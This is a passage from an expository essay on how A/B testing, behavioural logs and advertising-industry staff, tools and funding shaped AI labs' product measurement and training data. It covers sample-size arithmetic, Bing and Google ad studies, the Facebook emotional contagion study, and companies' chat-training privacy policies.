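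A company that wants to test nearly everything runs short of users if each person can be in only one experiment. With a hundred simultaneous tests, each would get 1% of the traffic. *Overlapping Experiment Infrastructure* (Tang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2010) describes how Google, where experimentation was "practically a mantra", avoided this limit. Engineers divided the system's adjustable settings into layers and randomized users separately in each layer. One person could then be in tests of page design, search ranking and ads at the same time, and because the assignments were independent, the effects of the other tests averaged out. Settings that might clash had to share a layer, so that no user would get an unreadable page because one test turned the text blue and another turned the background blue.

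A/B testing spread. *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing* (2013) reported that more than 250 experiments ran on a typical day and that almost every visitor was in at least one. Google still works this way. InfoQ (2026) describes a system there that standardizes how teams across the company assign users and measure results, partly to stop experiments from interfering with each other. Smaller firms can buy testing software from suppliers such as Statsig, which OpenAI acquired in 2025.

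### How many users a test needs

An approximate formula gives the number of users needed in each group:

n = 16p(1 − p)/d²

Here p is the base rate, the share of users who normally take the action being measured, and d is the change to be detected. The 16 comes from two requirements. The difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level, and a real change of size d should pass that threshold in 80% of tests, which adds another 0.84. Squaring the total of 2.8 and doubling the result, because both groups contribute random variation, gives 15.7, which statisticians round up to 16.

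If the click rate is 2% and the relative change is 2%, as in the layout example, then p is 0.02 and d is 0.0004. This gives n = 16 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.0004², or about 1.96 million users per group.

OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For a harm that affects this share of users, detecting a 10% relative rise (p = 0.0007, d = 0.00007) requires about 2.3 million users per group. That is more than the click test required, even though the relative change is five times as large, because so few people in each group experience the harm.

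Many tests are much smaller. Suppose a company gives a new version to 100,000 people and keeps another 100,000 on the old one. If 40% of users normally return the next day, this test can reliably detect a rise as small as about 0.6 percentage points. About 70 people in the old group would suffer the harm, and a 10% rise would mean 77 in the new group. With counts this low, differences of a dozen often arise by chance, and the test would detect the 10% rise less than one time in ten. The harm would have to increase by about half for the test to detect it reliably.

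The company could correctly conclude that users like the change, then release something that harms an extra 70 people in every million. It could accurately report "no significant increase in harm", which is easy to misread as evidence of safety. OpenAI had favourable A/B results when it released a sycophantic version of ChatGPT in April 2025.

### Users who learn to ignore ads

Adding more users to a test doesn't help detect harm that takes longer to appear than the test lasts. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* (2020) notes that medical trials often follow patients for much longer than technology companies follow users. Google ran into this problem with its own advertising. Showing more ads raises revenue immediately, but people who keep seeing poor ads may gradually stop looking at them.

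*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how Google measured this "ads blindness". Simply running a test for months didn't work, because the immediate effect of showing more ads was much larger than the slow change in users' habits, and that immediate effect varied with the seasons and with other updates to the system.

The researchers solved this by ending the test and showing both groups the same pages. Any remaining difference in how often people clicked had to come from what they had experienced before. To follow the change as it happened, the researchers also took a fresh sample each day of users who normally saw the old version and showed them the new one for that day only. They compared these users with people who had been seeing the new version all along, so the two groups saw the same ads and differed only in their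 histories.

Across ten changes to Google's ads, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level that depended largely on the quality of the ads, rising with good ads and falling with poor ones. Google used these results to build a long-term overall evaluation criterion (OEC). In 2011 it changed its ad auction to give more weight to users' satisfaction after they clicked an ad. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say had positive effects on both users and the business.

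This is good evidence that a company can correct a short-sighted metric, although it comes from Google's own staff. Yahoo's records support the same conclusion. *Empirical Evaluation Of Cost Of Annoying Ads* used natural experiments involving 10 million people and found that those who saw intrusive ads on Yahoo's front page visited, searched and clicked up to 6% less, an effect that continued over sixty days. But in both cases the company was losing clicks or visits, which it already counted. If a product slowly made people lonelier while they kept coming back, the company would see no such loss. Long-term studies are also slow. Each of Google's took about three months, so even Google had only a handful of results to build its models on.

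### Effects between users, unrecorded harms and small wins

An A/B test measures a change accurately only if what happens to one group doesn't affect the other, and messaging breaks this condition. If half the users of a social network get a tool that makes it easier to send messages, the other half receive more messages too, so the difference between the groups understates the tool's effect. If the tool also makes harassment easier, many of the victims will be in the group that doesn't have it. Both groups could then have equal numbers of victims, and the tool would look harmless. One remedy is to randomize whole communities or countries instead of individuals, but this leaves far fewer units to compare.

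A test also can't detect a change in something the company doesn't record. Software records clicks automatically, but lost sleep and quarrels at home happen away from the screen. Before it can analyze such effects, a company has to decide to look for them, usually with surveys or software that scans for warning signs.

Running thousands of tests also produces false positives. Suppose a company tries 1,000 ideas, of which 100 work and 900 do nothing. With 80% power, it will find 80 of the good ones. About 22 of the useless ones will also look like significant improvements by chance, so roughly one in five "wins" is false. Kohavi and colleagues report that Bing guards against this by crediting its search relevance team only for gains that show up again in a second test. The team has several hundred people, and its job is to raise a single metric by 2% a year.

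Repeated tests can still miss harms that accumulate across launches. Suppose a harm affects 0.07% of users, and each of 50 launches raises that rate by a relative 1%. Detecting one such increase would take about 228 million users per group, so no test will find it, but together the launches raise the rate by 64%. Each new version also becomes the baseline for the next test, so none of the tests measures the total increase. To measure it, a company has to withhold all the changes from a "holdout" group for months and compare that group with everyone else.

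### Feedback loops in Bing's ads

Advertising combines several of these difficulties. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, traced the feedback loops in the system that placed ads on Bing. Users who see too many irrelevant ads learn to ignore them or switch to a competitor. Advertisers adjust their bids based on what their clicks cost and bring in. As with Google's ads, the system learns only from the ads it shows.

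A/B tests work poorly for ad auctions. Each auction involves several advertisers, so it is hard to separate them into groups, and Bottou and colleagues thought it was probably impossible to control for users and advertisers at once. A test also requires a finished version of the change and typically takes a couple of months.

Old records are quicker to use than A/B tests, but they can lead to the wrong conclusion. On Bing, the second ad on the page got clicks 7.5% of the time when the system rated the top ad as strong, and 6.2% of the time otherwise, as if a strong top ad increased clicks on the ad below it. Splitting the pages by the system's rating of the second ad reversed the pattern in both groups. When the second ad had a low rating, its click rate was 4.8% with a strong top ad and 5.1% with a weaker one. When it had a high rating, its click rate was 15.6% with a strong top ad and 18.1%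 with a weaker one. The likely explanation is that people who are shopping click more on every ad, and that the top ad's rating partly reflects how many users are shopping. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

The paper's alternative is to add a little randomness to the live system and use the resulting records to answer many "what if" questions. Bing requires ads to reach a minimum score before they can appear above the search results. For five weeks the researchers multiplied this minimum by a random number on each page, usually between about half and 1.7. They could then estimate what a different setting would have done:

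estimated clicks per page = (1/n) × Σ yᵢ × P\*(mᵢ)/P(mᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the number of clicks on page i and mᵢ is the multiplier that page happened to get. P is the probability of that multiplier under the real system, and P\* is its probability under the imagined one. Pages that would have been more common under the imagined system count for more.

In a simpler case, a site shows layout A on half its pages and gets 4 clicks per 100 pages, and shows layout B on the other half and gets 6. To estimate the result of using B on 90% of pages without running a new test, an analyst weights each B page by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and each A page by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. The estimate is 5.8 clicks per 100 pages.

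Bottou and colleagues applied the method to 22 million result pages, and its estimates closely matched the results from a separate group of pages on which Bing had actually lowered the minimum by 18%. The randomness slightly increased the number of ads at the top of the page but did not significantly change clicks or revenue.

The method becomes unreliable for settings far from those the system has tried. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) tested it on more than 103 million ad displays from the advertising company Criteo. As a check, the tests included a quantity that should always equal 1. For ads showing three or more products, and for policies very different from the original, the calculated margin of error for this quantity did not include 1.

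The Bing estimates also assumed that users and advertisers wouldn't react to the change. The researchers had randomized individual pages rather than people, so their data couldn't show whether people grew tired of ads. They recommended tracking signs of user satisfaction, such as human ratings of ad relevance, alongside revenue. For advertisers, they proposed estimating how bids would shift once everyone had adjusted to a very small change.

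### Facebook's emotional contagion study

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people to see whether emotions spread between users. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes two parallel experiments. In one, Facebook hid some of the posts by users' friends that contained positive words, and in the other, it hid some that contained negative words. In the comparison groups, it hid posts at random.

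When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. These changes were tiny, at most 0.02 standard deviations. For an effect of d standard deviations, the sample-size formula becomes 16/d², so detecting an effect of 0.02 takes 40,000 people per group. Facebook had about 155,000 per group. The study measured words rather than feelings, and someone whose friends all seem gloomy may keep their good news to themselves.

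The publication caused an outcry, mainly about consent. The paper stated that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data use policy when they opened their accounts. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked, decided that its ethics board didn't need to review the project because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. Inder Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, then published an expression of concern. He acknowledged that US rules on research with human subjects didn't bind Facebook as a private company, but wrote that the data collection might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

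Kramer, who worked at Facebook, defended the purpose of the study by explaining that "we care about the emotional impact of Facebook" (quoted in Yarkoni, *In defense of In Defense of Facebook*). The legal scholar Michelle Meyer defended such experiments more generally. Her *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015) named the "A/B illusion", the tendency to regard a test of two practices as more suspect than imposing either one on everyone untested. Facebook's ranking algorithm was already hiding posts from all its users, and nobody outside the company knew how this affected their moods. Meyer told Nautilus that launching a platform had provoked no comparable outrage, but that people "freaked out" once randomization came in.

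Researchers disagree about how common this reaction is. A team led by Nina Mazar reproduced one of the original findings of "experiment aversion", but got different results after changing the scenarios and questions, and concluded that the effect was not robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the successful replication supported the opposite conclusion. Esade's *Why do people hate corporate experiments?* describes research by Uri Simonsohn and others in which reactions to hidden experiments ranged from indifference to fury. People disliked an experiment about as much as they disliked the worst thing it did to anyone.

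That last finding fits the Facebook case well, because deliberately hiding friends' happy news to see whether people become sadder sounds bad even without random assignment. The case also suggests that consent matters more for some tests than for others. Few people would expect a company to ask permission before testing a button colour, but a test that might lower someone's mood is closer to a medical trial.

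Matthew Salganik's textbook *Bit by Bit* reports the argument that the criticism led companies to stop publishing these experiments while they continued to run them, although the dispute may also have helped bring about an ethics review process at Facebook.

### Using tests to find harm

Randomized tests are among the best tools for detecting harm, provided the company measures it. Suppose people who use a chatbot for hours a day are more distressed than people who don't. The chatbot may be distressing them, or distressed people may be turning to it. It is hard to tell which from surveys and usage logs, for the same reason that Office's crash records couldn't explain why people kept their subscriptions. If the company randomly gives some users a version that encourages breaks, any later difference in distress between the groups is very likely due to the change.

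Companies already use tests this way for problems that cost them money. Amazon deliberately slowed its pages by a tenth of a second and found that sales fell by 1%. Microsoft ran an experiment with 3.8 million potentially affected users to test a defence against malware that was inserting extra ads into Bing's pages. Kohavi and colleagues report that protected users found what they wanted more often and came back more, and that all of Bing's key metrics improved. They add that tests often reveal unexpected damage, such as a new feature that causes crashes or takes clicks away from another.

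Large services can also recruit the required number of people more easily than small ones. Testing for the 0.07% harm takes about 4.6 million people in total, less than 1% of a service with 500 million users. The company could assign them to either a new safeguard or the existing product, so that nobody gets a version the company believes is worse.

Measuring the harm accurately is harder. If software that scans for signs of distress wrongly flags 0.5% of healthy users, false alarms far outnumber real cases, and the number of users needed in each test group rises from 2.3 million to more than 18 million. Better detection can therefore save a company more than recruiting extra users, but someone has to pay for it before there are any results.

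## User behaviour as training data

Logs of user behaviour became the main training data for industrial machine learning because users label the data for free. When somebody searches for "flights to Oslo" and picks the third result, the search engine records a query along with evidence of a good answer. Training software to detect distress, by contrast, requires examples that someone must pay people to label.

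### Data over theory

Halevy, Norvig and Pereira of Google made a well-known case for this approach in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009). They urged researchers to stop looking for elegant theories of language and learn from very large collections of examples instead. They pointed out that the biggest successes had come in speech recognition and translation, even though these are harder than tasks such as sorting documents by subject. They attributed this to the examples that already exist because people transcribe and translate every day for their own reasons, whereas hardly anyone marks the parts of speech in a sentence unless a researcher pays for it.

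Halevy and colleagues describe a system by Marius Paşca that learned from search query logs which attributes belong to which kinds of thing. Someone who types "Apple Computer stock price" wants to know the price, but the query is also evidence that companies have stock prices. The system reached 90% precision on its top ten attributes for each kind of thing, and it covered thousands of kinds.

A method that had seemed to fail could work when given far more data. James Hays and Alexei Efros wrote a program that removed an unwanted car or person from a photograph and filled the hole with pieces of other photographs. The results were poor when the program had thousands of photographs to draw on, but quite good when it had millions.

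Halevy and colleagues preferred simple models. KDnuggets' *Do We Need More Training Data or More Complex Models?* (2015) points out that they called a model simple if its design wasn't elaborate, however many parameters it had.

Having more users helps a search engine most with rare searches. Suppose one engine handles a billion searches a day and its rival handles 10 million, and both are testing which of two pages to rank first for a particular subject. People would click one page 30% of the time and the other 40%. The sample-size formula for A/B tests gives 16 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.1², or 336 searches per page and 672 in all. If one search in a thousand is for this subject, the large engine collects enough searches in about a minute and the small one in about an hour and a half. If one search in 10 million is for this subject, the large engine needs about a week and the small one nearly two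 years.

Halevy and colleagues observed that much web data consists of cases that are individually rare but together very common. Users who notice that one search engine handles unusual queries better may switch to it, which gives that engine more data to learn from. This loop isn't inevitable, because people have to notice the difference, and many use whichever engine came with their phone. Extra data also brings diminishing returns, since halving the margin of error takes four times as many clicks.

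### Behavioral surplus

The best-known critique of this arrangement is Shoshana Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). As Kenneth Lipartito summarizes it, companies need only some of the data they collect to provide their products and services. Zuboff calls the rest "behavioral surplus". A map app, for example, needs a driver's location to give directions, but it doesn't need to keep a record of every restaurant where the driver has stopped. Companies use the surplus to predict what people will do next, and they sell those predictions to other businesses.

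Clicks are harder to classify, because a click on a search result can improve the ranking for the next searcher and also help an advertiser find customers. Whether a click counts as surplus depends on what the company does with it.

Morozov (2019), in *Capitalism's New Clothes*, objected that Zuboff's book stresses surveillance at the expense of capitalism. If he is right, limits on data collection would leave sites with a commercial motive to keep users longer, since a site that chose its ads without personal data would still earn more from longer visits. Lucas, in *The Surveillance Business*, found it striking that a somewhat Marxist-sounding book had won the approval of Barack Obama, who had presided over a major expansion of government surveillance.

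Both sides of this argument describe a business that treats users largely as a source of signals. Users usually agree to this by accepting terms of service, as they did in Facebook's emotional contagion experiment. But people rarely read privacy policies, and reading all the ones they accept would take hundreds of hours, according to research cited in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

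### What influential papers valued

Researchers seldom discussed the people behind their data. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) examined the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion line by line and noted every property presented as desirable. They annotated more than 3,500 sentences and identified 59 values.

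Performance appeared in 96 of the papers, generalization in 89, building on past work in 88, quantitative evidence in 85, efficiency in 84 and novelty in 77. None mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Sixty-eight papers mentioned no need in society, and 98 mentioned no possible harm. None of the papers considered whether the people whose images filled large datasets had agreed to this use or even knew about it.

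Over the same decade, the share of papers with an author from a big technology company rose from 13% to 47%. The share with an author or funding from such a company rose from 21% to 66%.

The study is better evidence of what these papers contained than of why they contained it. Pairs of readers agreed on the values 87% of the time, although agreement was only moderate after correcting for chance. A paper may leave out users because it is a proof about optimization with no users to discuss, or because conference papers are short. The rise in corporate authorship doesn't show that companies introduced these values, because academic benchmarks had rewarded performance since the 1980s.

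### Text from the web

Language models learn by predicting the next word, so every word on a web page can serve as the label for the words before it, without clicks or manual labelling.

Halevy and colleagues trace this kind of data back to the Brown Corpus, a million words of English that linguists at Brown University had assembled by 1967. Researchers in speech recognition and translation later counted short sequences of words in much larger collections to estimate which word was likely to come next. In 2006 Google released counts from a trillion words of web pages, spelling mistakes included. The method therefore began before online advertising and developed separately from it. Google had the text because a search engine has to copy web pages before it can index them.

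The case for advertising's influence is weaker. Advertising paid for much of the work at Google, where Halevy and colleagues listed "user interactions" alongside text, links and images as material to learn from. This suggests that people at a search company could see web pages and click logs as similar resources. Advertising also affected the text itself, because people wrote many web pages to attract visitors to the ads on them.

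Consent is weaker for web text than for clicks. A person who clicks has at least accepted somebody's terms, but the author of an old forum post never agreed to anything with the company that trains on it. King and colleagues found that five of six large American developers acknowledged using public web data, and that OpenAI and Meta said this data might include personal information. California's privacy law, the strongest in the United States, doesn't cover most information that is already public. More websites now block the programs that collect text, but that only helps people who control the site, not someone whose neighbour wrote about them on a blog.

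### Chat logs

Chatbots gave developers a second source of text, directly from customers. King and colleagues analysed 28 documents on the privacy practices of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They concluded that all six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default, though for Amazon they relied on a notice inside the chatbot because its written policies did not address the subject. Policies also show only what companies allow themselves to do, and a company that "may" train on a conversation might never use it.

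The rules have since changed. The current ones are in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* and *Ads in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. For Meta, Naidu (2025) compared the old and new policies in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*.

| Company | Training on consumer chats | How a user can prevent it | Chats used to choose ads |
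|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, unless the user opts out | A setting, or a temporary chat | Yes, on the Free and Go plans |
| Anthropic | Yes, if the user's setting allows it | A setting, or deleting the chat | No; Claude has no ads |
| Google | Yes, while "Keep Activity" is on | Turning that setting off, or a temporary chat | No |
| Meta | Yes | No clear route, as of May 2025 | Yes, since December 2025 |

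Anthropic used to train on a conversation only if the user had explicitly agreed. In August 2025 it announced, in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), that it would ask every consumer to choose whether to allow training, and that existing users had to decide by 8 October to keep using Claude. It would keep chats for five years if the user allowed training and for 30 days if they refused. Anthropic presented this as giving people a choice. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic could now use chats unless the user had disabled the setting. Both descriptions are partly right, since a pop-up that people must answer is a clearer request than a clause in a long policy, but many people will accept whatever lets them get back to what they were doing.

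Google's controls have exceptions that a user could easily miss. If someone who has turned off Keep Activity sends feedback about a bad answer, Google can also use the last 24 hours of their chats to improve its models. Human reviewers read a sample of chats from users who leave the setting on, and Google keeps the reviewed chats for up to three years even if the user deletes them. The settings also don't stop Google from creating anonymized data from chats.

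OpenAI and Anthropic both exclude business customers' chats from training by default, and King and colleagues found that this was typical. They described the result as a two-tier system, in which organizations get privacy by default, while individuals have to ask for it, if they can get it at all.

Meta has gone furthest in connecting AI chats to its social media and advertising business. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December it would, in most regions, use people's conversations with its AI to personalize the posts and ads they see. In its example, someone who chats about hiking may see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and ads for boots. The Keyword's *Meta to use AI interactions to personalize ads* reported that users could not opt out, although Meta says they can adjust their ad preferences.

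Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health, politics or sexual orientation to show ads. It made no similar promise about recommended posts, and it didn't mention divorce or debt. The data that move from the chatbot into the advertising system are what Zuboff calls behavioural surplus, meaning data the service doesn't need, because a chatbot can answer a question about hiking without passing on the user's interest in boots. This transfer shows how closely the two systems are now connected, but it isn't evidence that the chatbot's training methods came from advertising.

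Chats can reveal far more than clicks. King and colleagues give the example of a person with HIV, who may tell a chatbot how they caught the virus as well as the diagnosis. Users also describe friends and relatives who haven't accepted any terms. Of the policies they reviewed, only Microsoft's described removing specific kinds of personal information from chats before training.

OpenAI and Anthropic say that training on conversations benefits users. OpenAI says it makes its models more accurate and safer, and Anthropic said the data would help its safety systems flag fewer harmless conversations. Neither company gave figures, but the reasoning is plausible. Real users ask things that testers wouldn't think of, and a developer who never sees those conversations can't easily find its model's mistakes.

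### Whose behaviour the model learns from

The people who use a product most contribute the most data to its logs. Suppose 10 of a chatbot's 100 users have 50 conversations a month each, and the other 90 have two each. The ten heavy users supply 500 of the 680 conversations, or 74%. If the developer weights every conversation equally in training, the model learns mainly from a tenth of its users.

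Birhane and colleagues found the same assumption in the papers they read, which measured performance as an average over equally weighted predictions and didn't discuss the choice. A developer could instead weight each person equally, but would have to know which conversations came from the same person. Removing names and account details protects privacy but makes this harder.

The training data excludes people who opt out, most business customers and anyone who has left. Suppose 1,000 people try a chatbot that flatters its users. Of these, 560 like the flattery, 140 put up with it and 300 dislike it enough to quit within a month. Only 56% of the original group liked the flattery, but 80% of those who remain do. A developer who trains on the second month's conversations will therefore overestimate how much users like flattery, and the next version may drive away some of the 140. Collecting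 more conversations from the people who stayed would make the 80% figure more precise without removing the bias. An A/B test could reveal the problem because it can keep counting everyone assigned at the start.

A user's silence is also ambiguous. If someone asks how much of a medicine to take and the conversation ends after the answer, they may have been satisfied, given up and called a pharmacist, or, worse, believed a wrong answer. The log is the same in all three cases. Developers can also train on users' reactions and edits, and public leaderboards collect users' votes, but this feedback comes only from people who chose to respond.

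Even a complete log would only record what people did. If someone asks a chatbot for a furious resignation letter at two in the morning, then copies and sends it, every measure in the log will indicate that the chatbot succeeded. The software can't observe whether the person regrets the letter at breakfast. Kleinberg and colleagues described the same gap between impulse and considered preference in people who scroll through feeds, but sending a letter can do more lasting damage than watching an extra half-hour of videos.

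Conversations have an advantage over clicks because people often explain what they want. A user may write "be honest, is this any good?" or "don't let me send this tonight", and a developer could train a model to take such requests seriously. Human review can also help. Google's reviewers mark answers that were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, so the model learns from their judgment as well as from the conversation. But the judgment is the reviewer's, and to find out whether the person with the resignation letter was glad of the help, the company would have to ask them a few days later.

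## People, tools and money that moved from advertising to AI labs

Hiring is the best-documented route from advertising to the AI labs, and most of the public record concerns OpenAI. In 2025 The Information found about 630 people on LinkedIn who listed OpenAI as their current employer and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, as a former one. They made up about 20% of OpenAI's roughly 3,000 employees and had their own channel on OpenAI's messaging system.

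The figure gives little information about what these people did at Meta. Some may have spent years tuning the news feed, while others may have been lawyers or speech researchers who never worked on it. If a third of the 630 had worked on feeds or ads, they would make up 7% of OpenAI's staff. It's also unclear whether 20% is unusual for a young company in the San Francisco area, where Meta is a very large employer of engineers. Meta was also hiring from OpenAI at the time.

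Some people at OpenAI worried about the company's direction. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads*, which summarizes the same reporting, an internal task force asked staff whether OpenAI was becoming "too much like Meta" and later "too much big tech". Mira Murati, a former chief technology officer, opposed the emphasis on user growth, and the change in culture reportedly contributed to her departure.

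### Fidji Simo, Nick Turley and their successors

The most senior of these hires was Fidji Simo, who spent a decade at Meta, where she rose to run Facebook, and then became chief executive of Instacart, a grocery delivery company. In May 2025, OpenAI put her in charge of a new Applications division, which combined its product teams with its marketing and commercial operations teams (Fortune, 2025). At her first all-staff meeting, Simo acknowledged that she and many others came from Meta and said she wasn't interested in repeating her time there. Two employees described the meeting to The Information, which reported that she hadn't reassured everyone. In *Joining OpenAI at 10*, Simo wrote that successful products "are not the endpoints at OpenAI". Both this statement of intent and her years at Facebook are weak evidence of what the division did.

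OpenAI had begun tracking usage more than two years before Simo arrived. Nick Turley, who joined in 2022 and later ran ChatGPT, described how the tracking began in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company, which it later bought, to count how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Until then, researchers had cared about whether a demonstration impressed people, as the image generator DALL-E had. Turley recalled them asking, "Why would it matter if people use the thing or not?" By April 2025 the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success.

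Turley's account is unusually good evidence because it records when a practice arrived, names a person who wanted it and notes that the existing staff objected. But it documents a transfer from consumer software in general, rather than from advertising specifically. Turley had worked at Instacart and at the file-storage company Dropbox. Instacart sells some ads, but both companies charge customers directly, and any business that depends on repeat customers has a reason to count them.

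The people in charge have since changed. Simo went on medical leave in April 2026 and, according to The Next Web's *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI's number two job*, gave up her post in July because of a chronic illness. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman had already taken over product strategy. Chief financial officer Sarah Friar and chief strategy officer Jason Kwon divided the rest of her duties. The Decoder's *Greg Brockman consolidates OpenAI's product teams* and TokenFeed described a wider reorganization in May. Kevin Weil also left, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026).

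| Person | Earlier employers | Post at OpenAI | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidji Simo | Meta, Instacart | Head of Applications | Part-time adviser since July 2026 |
| Nick Turley | Dropbox, Instacart | Head of ChatGPT | Enterprise division since May 2026 |
| Ashley Alexander | Instagram | Head of health products | Head of consumer products since May 2026 |
| Vijaye Raji | Microsoft, Meta, Statsig | Chief technology officer of Applications | Also runs infrastructure, ads, data science and growth |
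| Kevin Weil | Instagram, Twitter | Chief product officer, then head of science | Left in April 2026 |

An OpenAI co-founder now runs all of the company's products, and a former Instagram vice-president runs its consumer products. OpenAI has also hired from Meta for its new advertising business, according to the headline of The Information's *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices*.

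### From Bing's ads to OpenAI's safety tests

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela's career covers almost the whole route from advertising to AI labs. He trained in Spain as a telecommunications engineer, then earned a doctorate in machine learning and joined Microsoft's research lab in Cambridge in 2007. In OpenAI's *Careers at the Frontier* (2025), he recalled that when Bing launched in 2009, he started working to make its ads "less irrelevant".

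The result was a click-prediction system called adPredictor, which Graepel, Quiñonero Candela and colleagues described in 2010 in *Web-Scale Bayesian Click-Through Rate Prediction for Sponsored Search Advertising*. The system stored a best estimate of each weight and how uncertain that estimate was. Like Google's ad system, it adjusted uncertain weights faster than well-established ones, though by a different calculation. Microsoft and Yahoo both used adPredictor for their search ads. *Click Prediction with adPredictor at Microsoft Advertising* (Quiñonero Candela, Graepel and colleagues, 2016) put their combined share of the US search market at a third. Quiñonero Candela also traced the feedback loops in Bing's ads with Léon Bottou and other researchers.

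Stackforce's copy of Joaquin Quiñonero Candela's professional profile dates his move to Facebook to May 2012. He managed a team there that built the machine learning for ad delivery, which is a little different from choosing whom advertisers could target. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* lists him and Ralf Herbrich, another of adPredictor's creators, as authors. The Facebook team compared the Bing method with logistic regression and found them about equally accurate. This is a clear, documented case of the same people carrying a named method from one company to another, but both companies sold ads.

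From 2014 to 2018, Quiñonero Candela ran Facebook's Applied Machine Learning group, which supplied models and tools to the whole company. He then spent three years working on the responsible use of AI, first in a lab he founded and, from November 2019, as technical lead for Responsible AI, which worked on problems including bias in Facebook's models. After two years at LinkedIn, he joined OpenAI in early 2024.

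He first worked there on a very small team studying how people interact with AI. He then led Preparedness, the team that tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack, and whether they might pursue aims of their own. The profile dates the start of that role to March 2024, but Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* dates it to July. July is more likely, since Quiñonero Candela described working on the small team first, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI reassigned his predecessor in mid-2024. In spring 2025 he became an intern on OpenAI's health team to get back to writing code. He ran recruiting from June 2025 to February 2026, then returned to technical work. Dylan Scandinaro now heads Preparedness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*.

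None of Quiñonero Candela's recorded jobs at OpenAI involved setting engagement targets. He praised Preparedness for designing tests and measuring risks instead of holding "vibe-based discussions". He had written a thesis on statistical methods before he worked on ads, so he may not have learned this preference from ad experiments.

### Statsig

A/B testing at OpenAI has a more direct link to the social media companies. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced that it was buying Statsig, which sells software for running experiments on a product's users (*Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig*, 2025). The price was $1.1 billion, according to *The Billion-Dollar Bet* (2025). Vijaye Raji, Statsig's founder and chief executive, had spent ten years leading engineering for consumer products at Meta. He took charge of engineering for ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming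 agent.

Statsig provides feature flags as well as A/B tests. The flags let a company turn on a feature for chosen users without releasing new software. A team can, for example, give a new version to 1% of users, watch the metrics, and then extend it to everyone or withdraw it.

OpenAI was already using Statsig for A/B testing before the purchase, and said the software had "played a central role in how we ship and learn quickly". The purchase brought the tool in-house and gave the man who built it authority over the products it tests. This is a documented transfer of both a tool and a person. But the software's users choose which metric to test, and they can choose distress as easily as return visits.

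### Chips, data centres and shared software

The same is true of hardware. In 2016, Google used its AI chips mostly for ads, search ranking, YouTube and its app store. In October 2025 Anthropic, which runs no ads in its chatbot, announced that it would use up to a million of them. Google had redesigned the chips several times by then, partly for language models, but feeds and ads had helped to justify their long development.

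In an April 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Mark Zuckerberg explained why Meta had so many graphics processors, the chips most commonly used to train AI. He said Meta had fallen behind TikTok in recommending short videos and needed more processors to catch up. He ordered twice as many as that job required, in case something else came along, and the surplus helped when Meta began training large language models. Nvidia first developed graphics processors for video games, not for advertising.

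The software also has mixed origins. Facebook's AI researchers released PyTorch, a toolkit for building and training neural networks, in 2017, and OpenAI publicly adopted it as its standard in January 2020. But PyTorch grew out of Torch, which researchers in Switzerland had begun in about 2002, before Facebook existed. PyTorch adjusts a model to reduce whatever error the programmer defines, whether in predicting clicks or protein shapes.

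### What advertising paid for

Advertising brought in about 77% of the revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company, in 2023, and about 98% of Meta's. That year Alphabet spent $45 billion on research and development, and Meta spent $38 billion. Their accounts don't show which revenue paid for AI research, and the research and development totals include work on products unrelated to AI. Still, neither company had another business large enough to pay for research on that scale.

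Ad revenue also helped pay for research on other subjects, including the Transformer, the central invention behind ChatGPT. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation. They published the design for anyone to use, and OpenAI used it a year later for its first GPT model. The Transformer built on "attention", a technique that lets a network give more weight to the relevant parts of a sentence. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had developed that technique in 2014, largely at the University of Montreal.

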